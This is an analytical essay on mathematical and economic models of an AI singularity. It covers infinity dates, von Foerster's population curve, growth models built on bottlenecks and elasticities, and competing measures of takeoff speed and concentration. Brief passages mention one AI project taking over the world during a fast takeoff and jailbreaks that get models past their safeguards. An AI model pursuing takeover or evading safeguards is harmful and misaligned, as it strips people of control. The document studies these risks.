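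Physicists faced a similar problem with black holes. Karl Schwarzschild's equations of 1916 contain one infinity at a black hole's event horizon and another at its centre. After decades of work, physicists established that the infinity at the horizon came from the choice of coordinates and disappears with a better choice, while the one at the centre remains in any coordinates. Ord suggests asking which of these two kinds any infinity in a model of AI is.

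The warning applies to METR's time horizon, which behaves somewhat like the time between mistakes. An infinite horizon would mean that a model could do the kinds of task in METR's tests at any length with perfect reliability. The model could still learn slowly or lack originality. The time horizon also measures duration rather than speed, so Ord doubts that its growth would make generation times collapse.

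Measures of efficiency have a different weakness. Much recent progress in AI comes from training on problems whose answers a computer can check. A system trained this way might do poorly where no such check exists, even with unlimited computing power.

### The population curve of 1960

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot's 1960 population curve is the best-known case of a real quantity predicted to become infinite on a definite date. According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, they fitted 24 estimates of world population to a growth rule with an exponent of almost exactly 2. Under this rule, population roughly doubles whenever the time left until the final date halves. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, notes that the population was doubling about every 30 years in 1960, and calculates that on the curve the doubling time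 would shrink to five years by 2016 and to six months by late 2025.

The exact day was a joke. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist, told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that it was von Foerster's birthday and that the date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. *Time* reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not really believe the population would become infinite.

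The curve tracked world population well for three decades. As late as 1987, Stuart Umpleby published an article in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the curve began to lose accuracy only around 1993. It predicted about 11 billion people in 2010 and 27 billion in 2020. The actual population has passed 8 billion, up from roughly 3 billion in 1960.

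The growth rate had departed from the curve much earlier. A hyperbola with an exponent of 2 requires the percentage growth rate to double between 1960 and 1993, but Shendruk notes that population growth peaked in the 1960s and that birth rates then began to fall. The population stayed close to the curve partly because it had first risen above it. Someone who checked only the population would have trusted the model for about 25 years after its central assumption had failed.

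Cohen says that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. His equation didn't, but the criticism is unfair to von Foerster himself. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, argues that von Foerster expected social, biological or ecological limits to act as a kind of thermostat for population. Von Foerster and his co-authors calculated that holding the population steady would require roughly halving the 1960 birth rate, which is about where the rate is today.

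The population is still growing, because a fall in births takes decades to stop growth. The United Nations expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and a co-author predict a peak of 9 billion in 2056, according to 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026). They think global fertility may fall below the level needed to replace each generation in 2026, the year in which the population was predicted to become infinite.

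### How to read a date of infinity

Some economists reject any model in which knowledge becomes infinite in a finite time. Sandberg describes a paper that rejects such models and also those in which knowledge started from zero at a definite date in the past. Together these requirements leave only an exponent of exactly 1, which gives exponential growth. Sandberg objects that a model does not have to hold for ever. The population curve supports him, because the economist Michael Kremer later found that population growth had sped up over most of human history. A modeller who insisted on a constant percentage rate would have missed this.

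Solomonoff took infinities in science as a sign that the equations stop being valid as the date approaches. Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, whom Sandberg quotes, say that singularities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". The date is therefore best read as a limit on how long the model can hold. If a quantity cannot become infinite, the rule that describes its growth has to fail before that date, and it may fail long before, as the rule for population did about sixty years early.

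The equation also doesn't show what will replace it. Von Foerster's curve would have been the same whether famine, crowding or smaller families ended the acceleration, though these would have affected people very differently. Suppose someone fits a hyperbola to AI progress and it reaches infinity in 2031. If the measure can't become infinite, the growth rule must stop holding by 2031, but the cause might be a shortage of chips, a minimum time between generations or a government's decision to stop. AI might by then be slightly better than today's or too advanced for people to follow.

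Modellers can get earlier warning of the break by watching the growth rate, which for population turned well before the level did. Ord would also track generation time, and suggests that governments could require the leading AI companies to report theirs.

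## Economic models of explosive growth

Economic models of the singularity concern output, the value of everything an economy produces in a year. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones distinguish two forms. In a Type I growth explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but output stays finite at every date, as when a quantity A increases at the rate A log A. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a definite date, as in hyperbolic growth. They read Kurzweil as predicting Type I and Vinge as predicting Type II, although Vinge said in 2005 that nothing has to become infinite.

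Explosive growth usually means something milder than either, with world output rising by 30 per cent a year or more, compared with a recent average of about 3 per cent. AI need not push growth to either extreme. In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek write that standard growth models also allow for a one-off permanent rise in the growth rate, or even a fall.

### How people, ideas and output fed one another

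A thousand farmers can use the same plough design, so an idea takes no more work to invent when more people use it. A larger population also contains more potential inventors. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) combines these two points with Thomas Malthus's view that the available technology limits population size. In the resulting model, better technology feeds more people, who then invent more technology.

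The economist Charles Jones described the step from people to ideas with an equation that many later models use:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^φ

A is the stock of ideas, L is the number of researchers, and δ is the productivity of each one. The exponent λ is 1 if twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and lower if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ is positive if old ideas help people find new ones, and negative if the easy ideas are found first.

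In Kremer's simplest version, everyone is a potential inventor and both exponents are 1, so technology grows at a rate proportional to population. Because population keeps pace with technology, population also grows at a rate proportional to its own size, which gives the hyperbola that von Foerster had fitted in 1960. The result changes little if each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage (φ = 0). A population eight times as large still grows about four times as fast.

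The loop broke because, above a certain income, people tend to have fewer children as they get richer, so a higher A no longer raises L. If φ is below 1, a constant number of researchers then produces ever slower percentage growth in A. Steady growth requires the number of researchers to keep rising. If that number grows at rate n, the growth rate of A settles at λn/(1 − φ). Economists call this semi-endogenous growth theory.

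Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues estimated how fast ideas get harder to find. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses their values, a λ of 1 and a φ of −2. With these values, after the stock of ideas doubles, it takes eight times as many researchers to keep it growing at the same percentage rate. If the number of researchers grows by 1 per cent a year, the stock of ideas grows by only a third of 1 per cent.

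AI could restore the feedback loop, because an economy can turn output into AI workers much as it once turned food into people. Ord describes a case in which AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. If A measures how efficiently the AI uses them, the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to A, and the total exponent on A becomes λ + φ. Progress explodes if this sum is above 1. It would not explode with a φ of −2, but that value comes from the wider economy and may be wrong for AI software.

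An economy can also build more machines, which makes the feedback stronger. Suppose machines do all the work and each year produce goods worth 40 per cent of their own value. If their owners reinvest a fifth of this, they add 8 per cent to the stock of machines, and if 5 per cent wear out, the stock grows by 3 per cent. Doubling the machines' productivity raises the growth rate to 11 per cent, and doubling it again gives 27 per cent. Steady technical progress would therefore give Type I growth. Aghion and colleagues show that growth can be Type II if machines also do the research. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth explodes even with a φ of −2 once machines can do every task.

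### What the long-run record supports

Kremer's population estimates go back a million years. A few of them show the pattern:

| Date | World population | Yearly growth in the period that followed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.0045% |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.056% |
| 1650 | 545 million | 0.23% |
| 1800 | 900 million | 0.58% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% |

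Between 10,000 BC and 1960, population rose about 750-fold and its growth rate about 450-fold. The two rose roughly in proportion, as Kremer's model predicts, although the early figures are very uncertain and the pattern had long interruptions. For example, population shrank in the fourteenth century, when the Black Death struck.

Two quantities can rise together without one causing the other, so Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another. Those that started with larger populations grew faster in both technology and population. Modern countries can't be used for this test because ideas cross borders. Belgium, for example, is rich thanks to inventions made by far more people than live there. The comparison is good evidence that more people produce more ideas, though the larger societies may also have had better land.

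David Roodman extended this approach from population to world output in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He fitted a growth model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. The model includes random shocks, so it gives a range of dates for infinite output, with a median of 2047. That date deserves little weight because world output has grown more slowly since the 1960s, whereas the curve requires growth to speed up, and because most of the data come from the time when extra output still led to population growth.

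Robin Hanson's growth modes of hunting, farming and industry suggest that economic growth speeds up in sudden jumps rather than along a smooth curve. Output doubled more than a hundred times as fast in each new mode as in the one before. If another jump of similar size followed, output would double every nine to sixteen days. Two jumps are far too few to establish a rule, and the calculation does not include a cause for a third.

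By contrast, American income per person has grown steadily at about 2 per cent a year for the past 150 years, as Charles Jones points out in an article summarised in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). The trend did not change with the arrival of electric power, antibiotics or the internet, or as computers improved so much that an ordinary desktop now has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) also considers a gloomier reading, that growth would have slowed without these inventions and that AI may merely keep it at 2 per cent for a while longer.

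### Nordhaus's six tests

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for signs that economic growth was about to accelerate sharply. The cost of a standard computation fell by 53 per cent a year from 1940 to 2014. He argued that this need not affect the whole economy, because production also needs labour, energy and materials. The effect depends mainly on whether cheap information can replace these inputs.

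If firms can easily replace labour with information, growth speeds up even when the pace of invention stays the same. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, describes one of Nordhaus's simulations, in which the number of workers is constant and technology makes capital 10 per cent more productive every year. Because this substitution is fairly easy in the simulation, capital gradually takes over production and growth accelerates.

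Nordhaus derived six predictions from this model, and four of them failed because the data trended the opposite way. Productivity growth, for example, should have been speeding up but was slowing down. Another sign would be capital's share of income approaching 100 per cent. A forum post, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, reports his conclusion that the singularity will not arrive before 2100.

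The tests are sensible, but they can't support such a distant date. Their data predate current AI systems, and accelerating growth can look ordinary until quite late. Capital's share of income in American private business has since moved in the predicted direction. It rose from 33 per cent in 2000 to 42 per cent in 2023, according to Jones and Tonetti, but is still far below 100 per cent.

Nordhaus also compared prices and spending across 89 categories of American consumption from 1929 to 2012. When a product's relative price fell, its share of spending generally fell too, because people did not buy enough extra to offset the lower price. Rapid progress therefore tends to make an industry a smaller part of the economy, and growth depends more and more on the industries that improve slowly. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

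### Why infinite productivity can have a finite effect

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one thing can replace another. If the elasticity is one half, a 1 per cent fall in a product's relative price raises its relative use by only half a per cent. Tea and coffee have a high elasticity, while engines and wheels have one close to zero because extra engines cannot replace a missing wheel, however cheap they are.

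Suppose AI takes over work that accounts for 90 per cent of the economy's costs, while people keep the other 10 per cent. With an elasticity of one half, and every quantity starting at 1, output is

Y = 1 / (0.9/M + 0.1/H)

where M is the amount of work machines do and H is the amount people do. If M rises tenfold, output rises to 5.3. If M rises a hundredfold, output rises to 9.2. When M is infinite, the first fraction disappears and output is 10. Infinite productivity in nine-tenths of the work has therefore raised output only tenfold, and most of that gain came long before infinity.

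Jones and Tonetti give the general formula. If work with a share s of total costs becomes infinitely productive, output is multiplied by (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)), where σ is the elasticity. The table applies this to several shares:

| Work that becomes infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of costs | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 | Infinite |
| All cognitive work, a third of costs | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 | Infinite |
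| 90% of costs | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 | Infinite |
| 99% of costs | 7.2 | 100 | 1 million | Infinite |

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3, which implies that AI that did every cognitive job with infinite productivity would raise output by less than a fifth. The result is extremely sensitive to the elasticity. Evidence from ordinary price changes may be a poor guide to what happens when a price falls to nearly zero, because firms would have strong reasons to redesign their work around whatever had become nearly free.

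The tenfold limit also assumes that nobody changes jobs. If AI took over the work of 90 per cent of people, and they all moved into the remaining tasks and did them equally well, H would rise tenfold and output a hundredfold. In practice, an accountant can't quickly become a good nurse, and some bottlenecks, such as land and energy, aren't labour.

With an elasticity of 1, growth can explode before AI does every task. Aghion and colleagues describe a case in which machines do half the tasks in production and half in research, and output becomes infinite in finite time if ideas raise output strongly enough. Jones has since marked an error in the published proof. He credits Philip Trammell with a correct proof and links to another by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.

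Some bottlenecks might remain even if machines did all the work. The fastest computers became about 10¹¹ times as fast between 1943 and 2016, but power stations improved only modestly, because thermodynamics limits how much of the heat from fuel they can turn into electricity. Aghion and colleagues also describe how weak incentives could slow innovation. If AI lets rivals overtake each invention almost immediately, firms earn nothing from paying people to do the parts of research that AI can't do.

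### GATE and Jones's simulations

*GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, 2025) is a model of the world economy built by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. In the model, investment buys computing power and better algorithms. More computing power makes it possible to automate more kinds of work and run more digital workers. These workers raise output, and part of the extra output pays for further investment.

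Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, productivity growth up to 2023 would have been at least 87 per cent lower. The estimate assumes that existing machines would have kept improving at the tasks they already did. In their simulations of the future, advances in automation lead to more ideas, which lead to more automation. Growth therefore speeds up, but only slowly while people still do some essential tasks.

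| Simulation | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, machines improve as in American business since 1950 | 2.5% by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, all machines improve as fast as in the computer industry | Nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Jones, May 2026, progress like that of computer chips everywhere | 13% by 2040 |
| GATE, standard settings | Over 20% once AI can do 30% of tasks |
| GATE, standard settings | Over 30% once AI can do about 50–70% of tasks |
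| GATE, with three additional obstacles | 12% once AI can do 40% of tasks |

The two approaches differ more in their settings than in their logic. GATE's standard elasticity is about 0.6, twice Jones and Tonetti's. If work with a 90 per cent share becomes infinitely productive, the formula gives a gain of about 35 times with GATE's elasticity, compared with about 2.7 times with Jones and Tonetti's. GATE also lets the number of digital workers grow as fast as investment in computers allows.

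Both sets of numbers are fragile. GATE's standard settings give growth of 23 per cent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho (2025), who worked on the model, call extremely unlikely in *AI and explosive growth redux*. The same settings give an ideal AI investment of $25 trillion for 2025, when the largest commitments were around $500 billion. Potlogea and Ho tried to lower the model's growth forecasts by adding cautious investors, benefits that AI firms cannot capture, and workers who can't change jobs. Growth still exceeded 30 per cent around the point where AI could do everything.

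Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT to list tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over, a measurement they call "heroic". The results suggest that machines in American business improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If the true rate of automation were half of what ChatGPT reported, this minimum would fall to 0.1 points.

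In the more dramatic of the two simulations, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need a person. In the cautious one, whether machines will eventually do everything makes almost no difference for about 75 years. An economy heading for an explosion would look the same as one heading for stagnation until well into the second half of the century, so we can't tell from today's growth figures which one we have.

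### Is growth of 30 per cent a year plausible?

The case for explosive growth rests on how quickly AI workers could multiply. A human workforce takes decades to double, but firms can copy an AI as fast as they can add computers to run it. Potlogea and Ho think this makes very low probabilities of explosive growth hard to defend. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor replies to Jones that he expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones allows.

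Most economists expect far less growth. Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add less than 2 per cent in total to American output over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and estimated that AI would raise productivity growth by about 0.7 percentage points per year, which is much larger but still far below explosive growth.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagree more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how quickly AI will progress. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) likewise attributes the dispute between the two groups largely to bottlenecks, which economists treat as a serious constraint. The mathematical results of 2026 could therefore have surprised a forecaster without giving them much reason to change their forecast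 for output.

Under the bottleneck formula, if all cognitive work became infinitely productive and nothing else changed, output would rise by 19 per cent with Jones and Tonetti's elasticity and by about 87 per cent with GATE's. An economy growing at 30 per cent a year would achieve the smaller gain in eight months and the larger one in less than two and a half years. After that, growth could continue at the same pace only if displaced workers moved into the remaining jobs, AI rapidly improved other technologies, or robots took over physical work as well.

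Growth of 30 per cent is therefore plausible in an economy where machines do nearly everything, including building more machines, but much less plausible while AI mainly does work on computers. Potlogea and Ho advise against confidence in either direction. They are right, because the answer depends heavily on an elasticity that nobody has measured under such conditions.

### Why output could lag behind superhuman AI

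Aghion and colleagues model a superintelligence by separating cognitive tasks from physical ones. In their model, AI improves itself until its productivity at cognitive tasks is infinite. If physical tasks are essential, output is still limited by productivity at those tasks, and output explodes only if the AI can also keep improving physical technology without limit. Machines could therefore far surpass people in every intellectual field while economic growth remained ordinary.

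Even a very good robot design would take time to have a large effect. Suppose robots initially do a thousandth of the world's physical work and their number doubles every year. They would do only about 3 per cent of it after five years, and all of it after ten.

Slow adoption could add further delay. Jones notes that electricity and computers took about fifty years to change the economy, and that self-driving cars were still spreading more than twenty years after a US government race for them in 2005. GATE leaves out much of this delay because it counts a task as automated once AI can do it, whether or not anyone uses AI for it. Regulation, contracts and habit can delay that use considerably.

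AI could become dangerous before it speeds up growth. Jones argues that bottlenecks slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because damage to a single essential part can stop a whole system. An AI that was superhuman only at software engineering might add little to output, yet somebody could use it to attack the financial system.

GDP, the standard measure of output, might also miss much of the change. It values most products at their market prices, so something that becomes nearly free can end up counting for almost nothing. Computers are everywhere, but falling prices have kept information technology at only a few per cent of American GDP. If people stopped paying lawyers for simple contracts because AI wrote them for free, the fees would disappear from GDP even though people still had their contracts.

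*AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, cites work by Diane Coyle and John Lourenze Poquiz, who argue that national accounts may understate AI's contribution when it improves quality or saves time. Conversable Economist adds that AI's most valuable result might be better health. If AI research gave people several more decades of healthy life, GDP would include the price of the treatments and the work people did in those years, but not the value of being alive.

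## Takeoff: how fast, how smooth and how concentrated

Machines could surpass people years before economic output showed it, so a takeoff that is fast in the laboratory can look slow in the national accounts. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, which leaves both ends loose. AI Impacts notes that the criteria for saying that a takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous. Writers also use the word to discuss three different properties of the passage:

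- Duration is the time between a stated starting level of AI and a stated finishing level.
- Continuity is whether each advance is about as large as recent progress would lead people to expect. A discontinuous takeoff contains a jump far above the trend.
- Concentration is how much of the most advanced AI a single project controls while the takeoff happens.

A takeoff is fast, continuous and shared if the best systems double in ability every week for three months and ten companies keep pace with one another. It is slow but discontinuous if one laboratory's system jumps overnight from the level of an average person to that of a leading scientist, then takes thirty years to get far beyond the scientist's level.

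The terms "hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff" blur these properties. In his 2005 talk, Vinge describes a hard takeoff as one that takes perhaps less than 100 hours and has no obvious precursors, which combines duration with continuity. A hard takeoff need not come from a single project racing ahead, as others picture it. *Singularity* (Vinge 1998) ranks first among the possibilities a "very hard takeoff" arising from many small computing systems spread through the world. Neither term fits the takeoff expected by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, which AISafety.info describes as continuous but eventually very fast.

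### Bostrom's ratio

The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures duration in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). His clock starts when a machine reaches the human level in general and stops when it is radically superintelligent. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one takes months or years, and a fast one takes minutes to days. Katja Grace, who ran a reading group on the book, sets out his reasoning in *Superintelligence 6*. It centres on a ratio:

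rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, most of the effort comes from people. After a point that Bostrom calls the crossover, most of it comes from the system itself.

Reaching the crossover, where a system contributes as much to its own improvement as people do, doesn't guarantee a fast takeoff. Suppose a system starts at 1 on some scale of intelligence, people supply 10 units of effort a year, and the system supplies as many units a year as its score. If each extra point takes 10 units, the system reaches the crossover, at a score of 10, after about six years. The time it then takes to reach 100 depends on recalcitrance, the effort needed for each extra point. It takes about 17 years if recalcitrance stays the same, 6 if it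 falls in inverse proportion to the score, and 73 if it rises in proportion to the score.

Bostrom thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is likely. He argues that human-level AI would attract money and talent, and that it might be easy to improve further because it could quickly read the whole internet or run on much more hardware. Grace objects that developers would probably have used up these easy gains before AI reached the human level. Language models support her objection about reading the internet, since developers trained them on much of it while the models were still weak at most work.

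She also doubts that the crossover is close. If Google's staff spent 0.5 per cent of their time searching, making the search engine 10 per cent faster would save them only 0.05 per cent of their working time. A better product noticeably speeds up the next improvement only if it does a large part of its makers' work. AI that writes code and runs experiments is much closer to doing that than a search engine was.

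The ratio holds by definition, so it cannot predict anything until someone estimates its numerator and denominator. It also requires a scale for measuring intelligence, which nobody has agreed on.

### Christiano's doubling test

In 2018 Christiano proposed a test of takeoff speed based on economic output, which avoids the need to measure intelligence. As AI Impacts quotes it, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, roughly six times the recent average, so even a slow takeoff would be very fast by historical standards.

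If output grew by 10, 15, 25 and 30 per cent in successive years and then by 100 per cent, the takeoff would be slow, because output would have slightly more than doubled in the first four years. If it grew by 3, 5, 10 and 40 per cent and then by 100 per cent, the takeoff would be fast, because output would have risen by only 67 per cent in the first four years.

Christiano expects a slow takeoff because it is usually easier to build a worse version of something first. If somewhat weaker AI is nearly as useful as AGI, it should transform the economy before AGI arrives. The test therefore measures how much warning people get from changes in the economy, not how long machines take to get from one level of ability to another.

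That warning depends on people using the weaker systems. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes a world in which AI improves gradually but has no major economic effect until it is about to become transformative. By Christiano's test, this takeoff would count as fast. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* similarly objects to using output growth as a proxy for the speed of takeoff. The objection is a good one for measuring AI, but less so for judging how much time society will have to notice and respond.

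### Davidson's model of the years before AGI

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measures an earlier period, which ends at about the point where Bostrom's begins. It runs from when AI could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when AI could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that firms could profitably reorganise their work around the AI within a year if they made it a priority, and that there are enough computers to replace everyone doing those tasks. Firms don't have to actually do so.

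Davidson divides a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute it takes to train the second AI than the first. Effective compute is the product of three things:

effective compute = quality of the algorithms × computing power per dollar × dollars spent on the largest training run

Doubling any one of them doubles the total. Davidson's best guess is that AGI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that can do 20 per cent of the tasks, but he finds anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible.

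| Calculation | Time from 20 per cent to 100 per cent |
|---|---|
| Simple estimate, without help from AI | About 8 years |
| Full model, without help from AI | About 12 years |
| Full model, with AI speeding up research and the economy | About 5 years |
| Median of many simulations with varied inputs | About 3 years |

The first row assumes that people increase effective compute a little more than threefold a year. The second adds bottlenecks, and the third also has AI take over part of the work on software, chips and the wider economy. The median of the simulations is lower still, partly because AI research is easier to automate than other work in many of them. Takeoff takes less than 0.8 years in one simulation in ten, and more than 12.5 years in one in ten.

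In Davidson's model, AGI that arrives early is also likely to arrive with less warning. If AGI is easy to build, it comes sooner, but the distance is also smaller, and companies can cross much of it by devoting more of the world's chips to one training run.

The result depends heavily on the guess of 10,000, for which Davidson has only weak evidence from machine learning and biology. His model also leaves out delays in putting new systems to use, and because it assumes that progress is continuous, it can't help decide whether there will be a jump.

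### Yudkowsky and Hanson: one basement or the whole economy

None of these measures includes concentration, the central issue in the best-known dispute about takeoff. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the arguments the two exchanged on a shared blog in 2008 and in person in 2011. "Foom" is a nickname for a sudden takeoff. In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky argued for the motion that whoever first achieved an intelligence explosion would soon dominate more of the world than the pioneers of farming or industry had, and Hanson argued against it.

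In Yudkowsky's "brain in a box in a basement" scenario, a small team finds a deep insight, combines it with published research and builds an AI that can reprogram itself. The AI improves so quickly that it outgrows all others before anyone else can react. Hanson thought this was possible and that somebody should work on preventing it, but he considered it unlikely. He asked how a tiny project could innovate faster than the rest of the world combined.

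Hanson draws his evidence from how gains spread after the arrival of humans, farming and industry, which began his three growth modes. Early humans displaced their rivals almost completely. About half of farming's spread came from farmers taking over land, and the other half from their neighbours copying them. The Industrial Revolution gave Edinburgh an advantage, but Edinburgh did not take over the world, because others could copy its methods and it needed their trade. In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson infers that such events are very rare and that their gains have become more widely shared.

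Hanson also gives the example of Douglas Engelbart, a computer scientist who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better tools, which would then help to build even better ones. Six years later his team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving tools, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thinks this happened because useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few big ones.

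Yudkowsky gives most weight to the difference between humans and chimpanzees. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, he notes that the two species share about 95 per cent of their genetic material and separated only a few million years ago, yet the difference between their brains is effectively discontinuous. He suggests that one improvement made the next more useful. He also observes that AI projects wrote most of their own code and took little from one another, so they resembled separate species more than trading partners. He thinks too little of what Engelbart's tools produced went into improving the tools themselves.

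Christiano has a good reply to the chimpanzee example. Evolution never selected chimpanzees for scientific ability, so it is no surprise that they are bad at science, but developers will try to make even their early systems useful. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how Christiano took over the gradualist side of the argument from Hanson.

Hanson has also argued that innovation is rarely "lumpy", meaning that most of it comes in small pieces. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he adds that academic progress, measured by citations per paper, is not lumpy in any field. This is reasonable evidence against a sudden jump, but citations measure attention, and a small change to an algorithm could have a large effect once AI can act on it.

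*What are reasonable AI fears* (Hanson, 2023) lists three things that a sudden local takeoff would combine: a very lumpy advance, a technology that broadly improves abilities, and a powerful technology that one project keeps secret for a long time. Each is rare, and if each had a one-in-ten chance and they were independent, all three would occur together once in a thousand cases. But a reader of the essay pointed out that the first two may not be independent, because an AI able to improve itself might produce both.

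The two men also disagree about what should count as evidence. Yudkowsky complains of "reference class tennis", in which each side picks the historical comparison it likes. Hanson replies that the past is only a weak guide, but that concepts economists have tested on real growth are safer than newly invented ones. Hanson is right that the burden of proof falls on anyone who predicts a fourth exception, but three events are too few to show how likely the next one is to be concentrated.

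Developments since 2008 have counted against some details on both sides. The leading AI systems came from companies with vast budgets, not from a basement. Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be uploaded human brains, but machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading. He also told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, which the mathematical results of 2026 make very hard to believe. Yudkowsky, according to AISafety.info, now thinks that large enough leaps may come first from ordinary engineering.

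A fast takeoff can itself lead to a concentrated one. Suppose one company is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If AI doubles in ability every year, the leader's system is about 1.2 times as capable as the rival's. If it doubles every week, the same lead makes it about 8,000 times as capable. The leader could gain this advantage without any discontinuity. Grace (2018) similarly thinks, in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, that someone could take over the world without a step change in anything, though she considers this less likely than a takeover that follows one. Leaks, purchases and copying would reduce the leader's advantage, as Hanson argues, if they happened quickly enough.

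### One imagined path on each measure

In a hypothetical scenario, AI becomes able to do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks in year 0 and all of them at the end of year 10, and is superintelligent two years later. Its ability rises smoothly throughout, and five companies have similarly capable systems. Regulation and habit delay adoption, so world output grows by only 3 per cent a year until year 10. It then grows by 8 per cent in year 11, 30 per cent in year 12 and 100 per cent in year 13.

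| Measure | What happens on this path | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 20 to 100 per cent of tasks | Takes 10 years | Slow compared with his median |
| Bostrom, human level to superintelligence | Takes 2 years | Moderate |
| Christiano, order of output doublings | Output rises by 49 per cent in the four years before it doubles in one | Fast |
| Vinge, soft or hard | Takes years, with plenty of warning | Soft |
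| Continuity | No jump in ability | Continuous |
| Concentration | Five companies stay close together | Shared |

Two people could agree on everything that happened along this path and still disagree about whether the takeoff was fast. Earlier adoption of the same AI systems would be enough to change Christiano's result to slow.

Duration matters most for learning from mistakes. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gives the example of jailbreaks, ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Developers can keep fixing jailbreaks as people find them in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one they might have to prevent every serious jailbreak before release, because the system could soon become too powerful to modify safely. On the imagined path, they would have ten years of practice with weaker systems, but only two years after AI reached the human level.

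### Which takeoffs would be a singularity for Vinge

In his 1998 message, Vinge restates his two main claims, that superhuman intelligence may soon exist and that the progress it brings would be harder to understand. He then lists three possibilities: a hard takeoff, a soft takeoff, and no singularity, or none that anyone can recognise. Both kinds of takeoff therefore count as a singularity, because his claims don't require a jump in ability or a single winner. The imagined path would qualify if people could no longer follow what the superintelligence was doing.

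The world economy could pass Christiano's test without meeting Vinge's first condition, because output might double in a year if firms ran billions of systems no more intelligent than a competent professional. Davidson's finishing line also requires only human-level performance. Systems at that level would meet Vinge's condition only if their speed made them superhuman in his weak sense.

A very gradual takeoff could fall into the third possibility because nobody would recognise it. One of Vinge's gentlest scenarios is "Metaman", in which humanity and its technology grow together into a kind of superhuman organism. He recalls that an audience member at a 1982 AI conference thought this had happened centuries ago.

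Vinge preferred a soft takeoff, although in 1998 he considered a very hard one most likely. He found it difficult to be optimistic about a hard takeoff, which he compared in 2005 to an avalanche or an earthquake. He liked the idea of enhancing human intelligence partly because it might let researchers keep up with events near the runaway. He thought it might not slow the transition but could allow some control.

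### How long forecasters expect the gap to last

80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* reports that in early 2026, after a period of scepticism about short timelines, many experts suddenly began to predict an imminent intelligence explosion. Those forecasts cover when the explosion would start but not how long it would last.

In 2023 Davidson guessed that the passage from AGI to superintelligence would take less than a year. He expected AGI to increase the effort going into AI software more than tenfold, when the efficiency of that software was already doubling about once a year. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) starts from AI that can fully automate AI research, but not necessarily every other job. It gives a probability of about 60 per cent that more than three years of progress would then fit into less than one year,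 and about 20 per cent that more than ten years would. Three years of progress would probably produce AI far beyond people in many broad fields, so these figures make a passage of about a year or less more likely than not. They assume that nobody pauses to check the systems, and Forethought has little confidence in the exact numbers.

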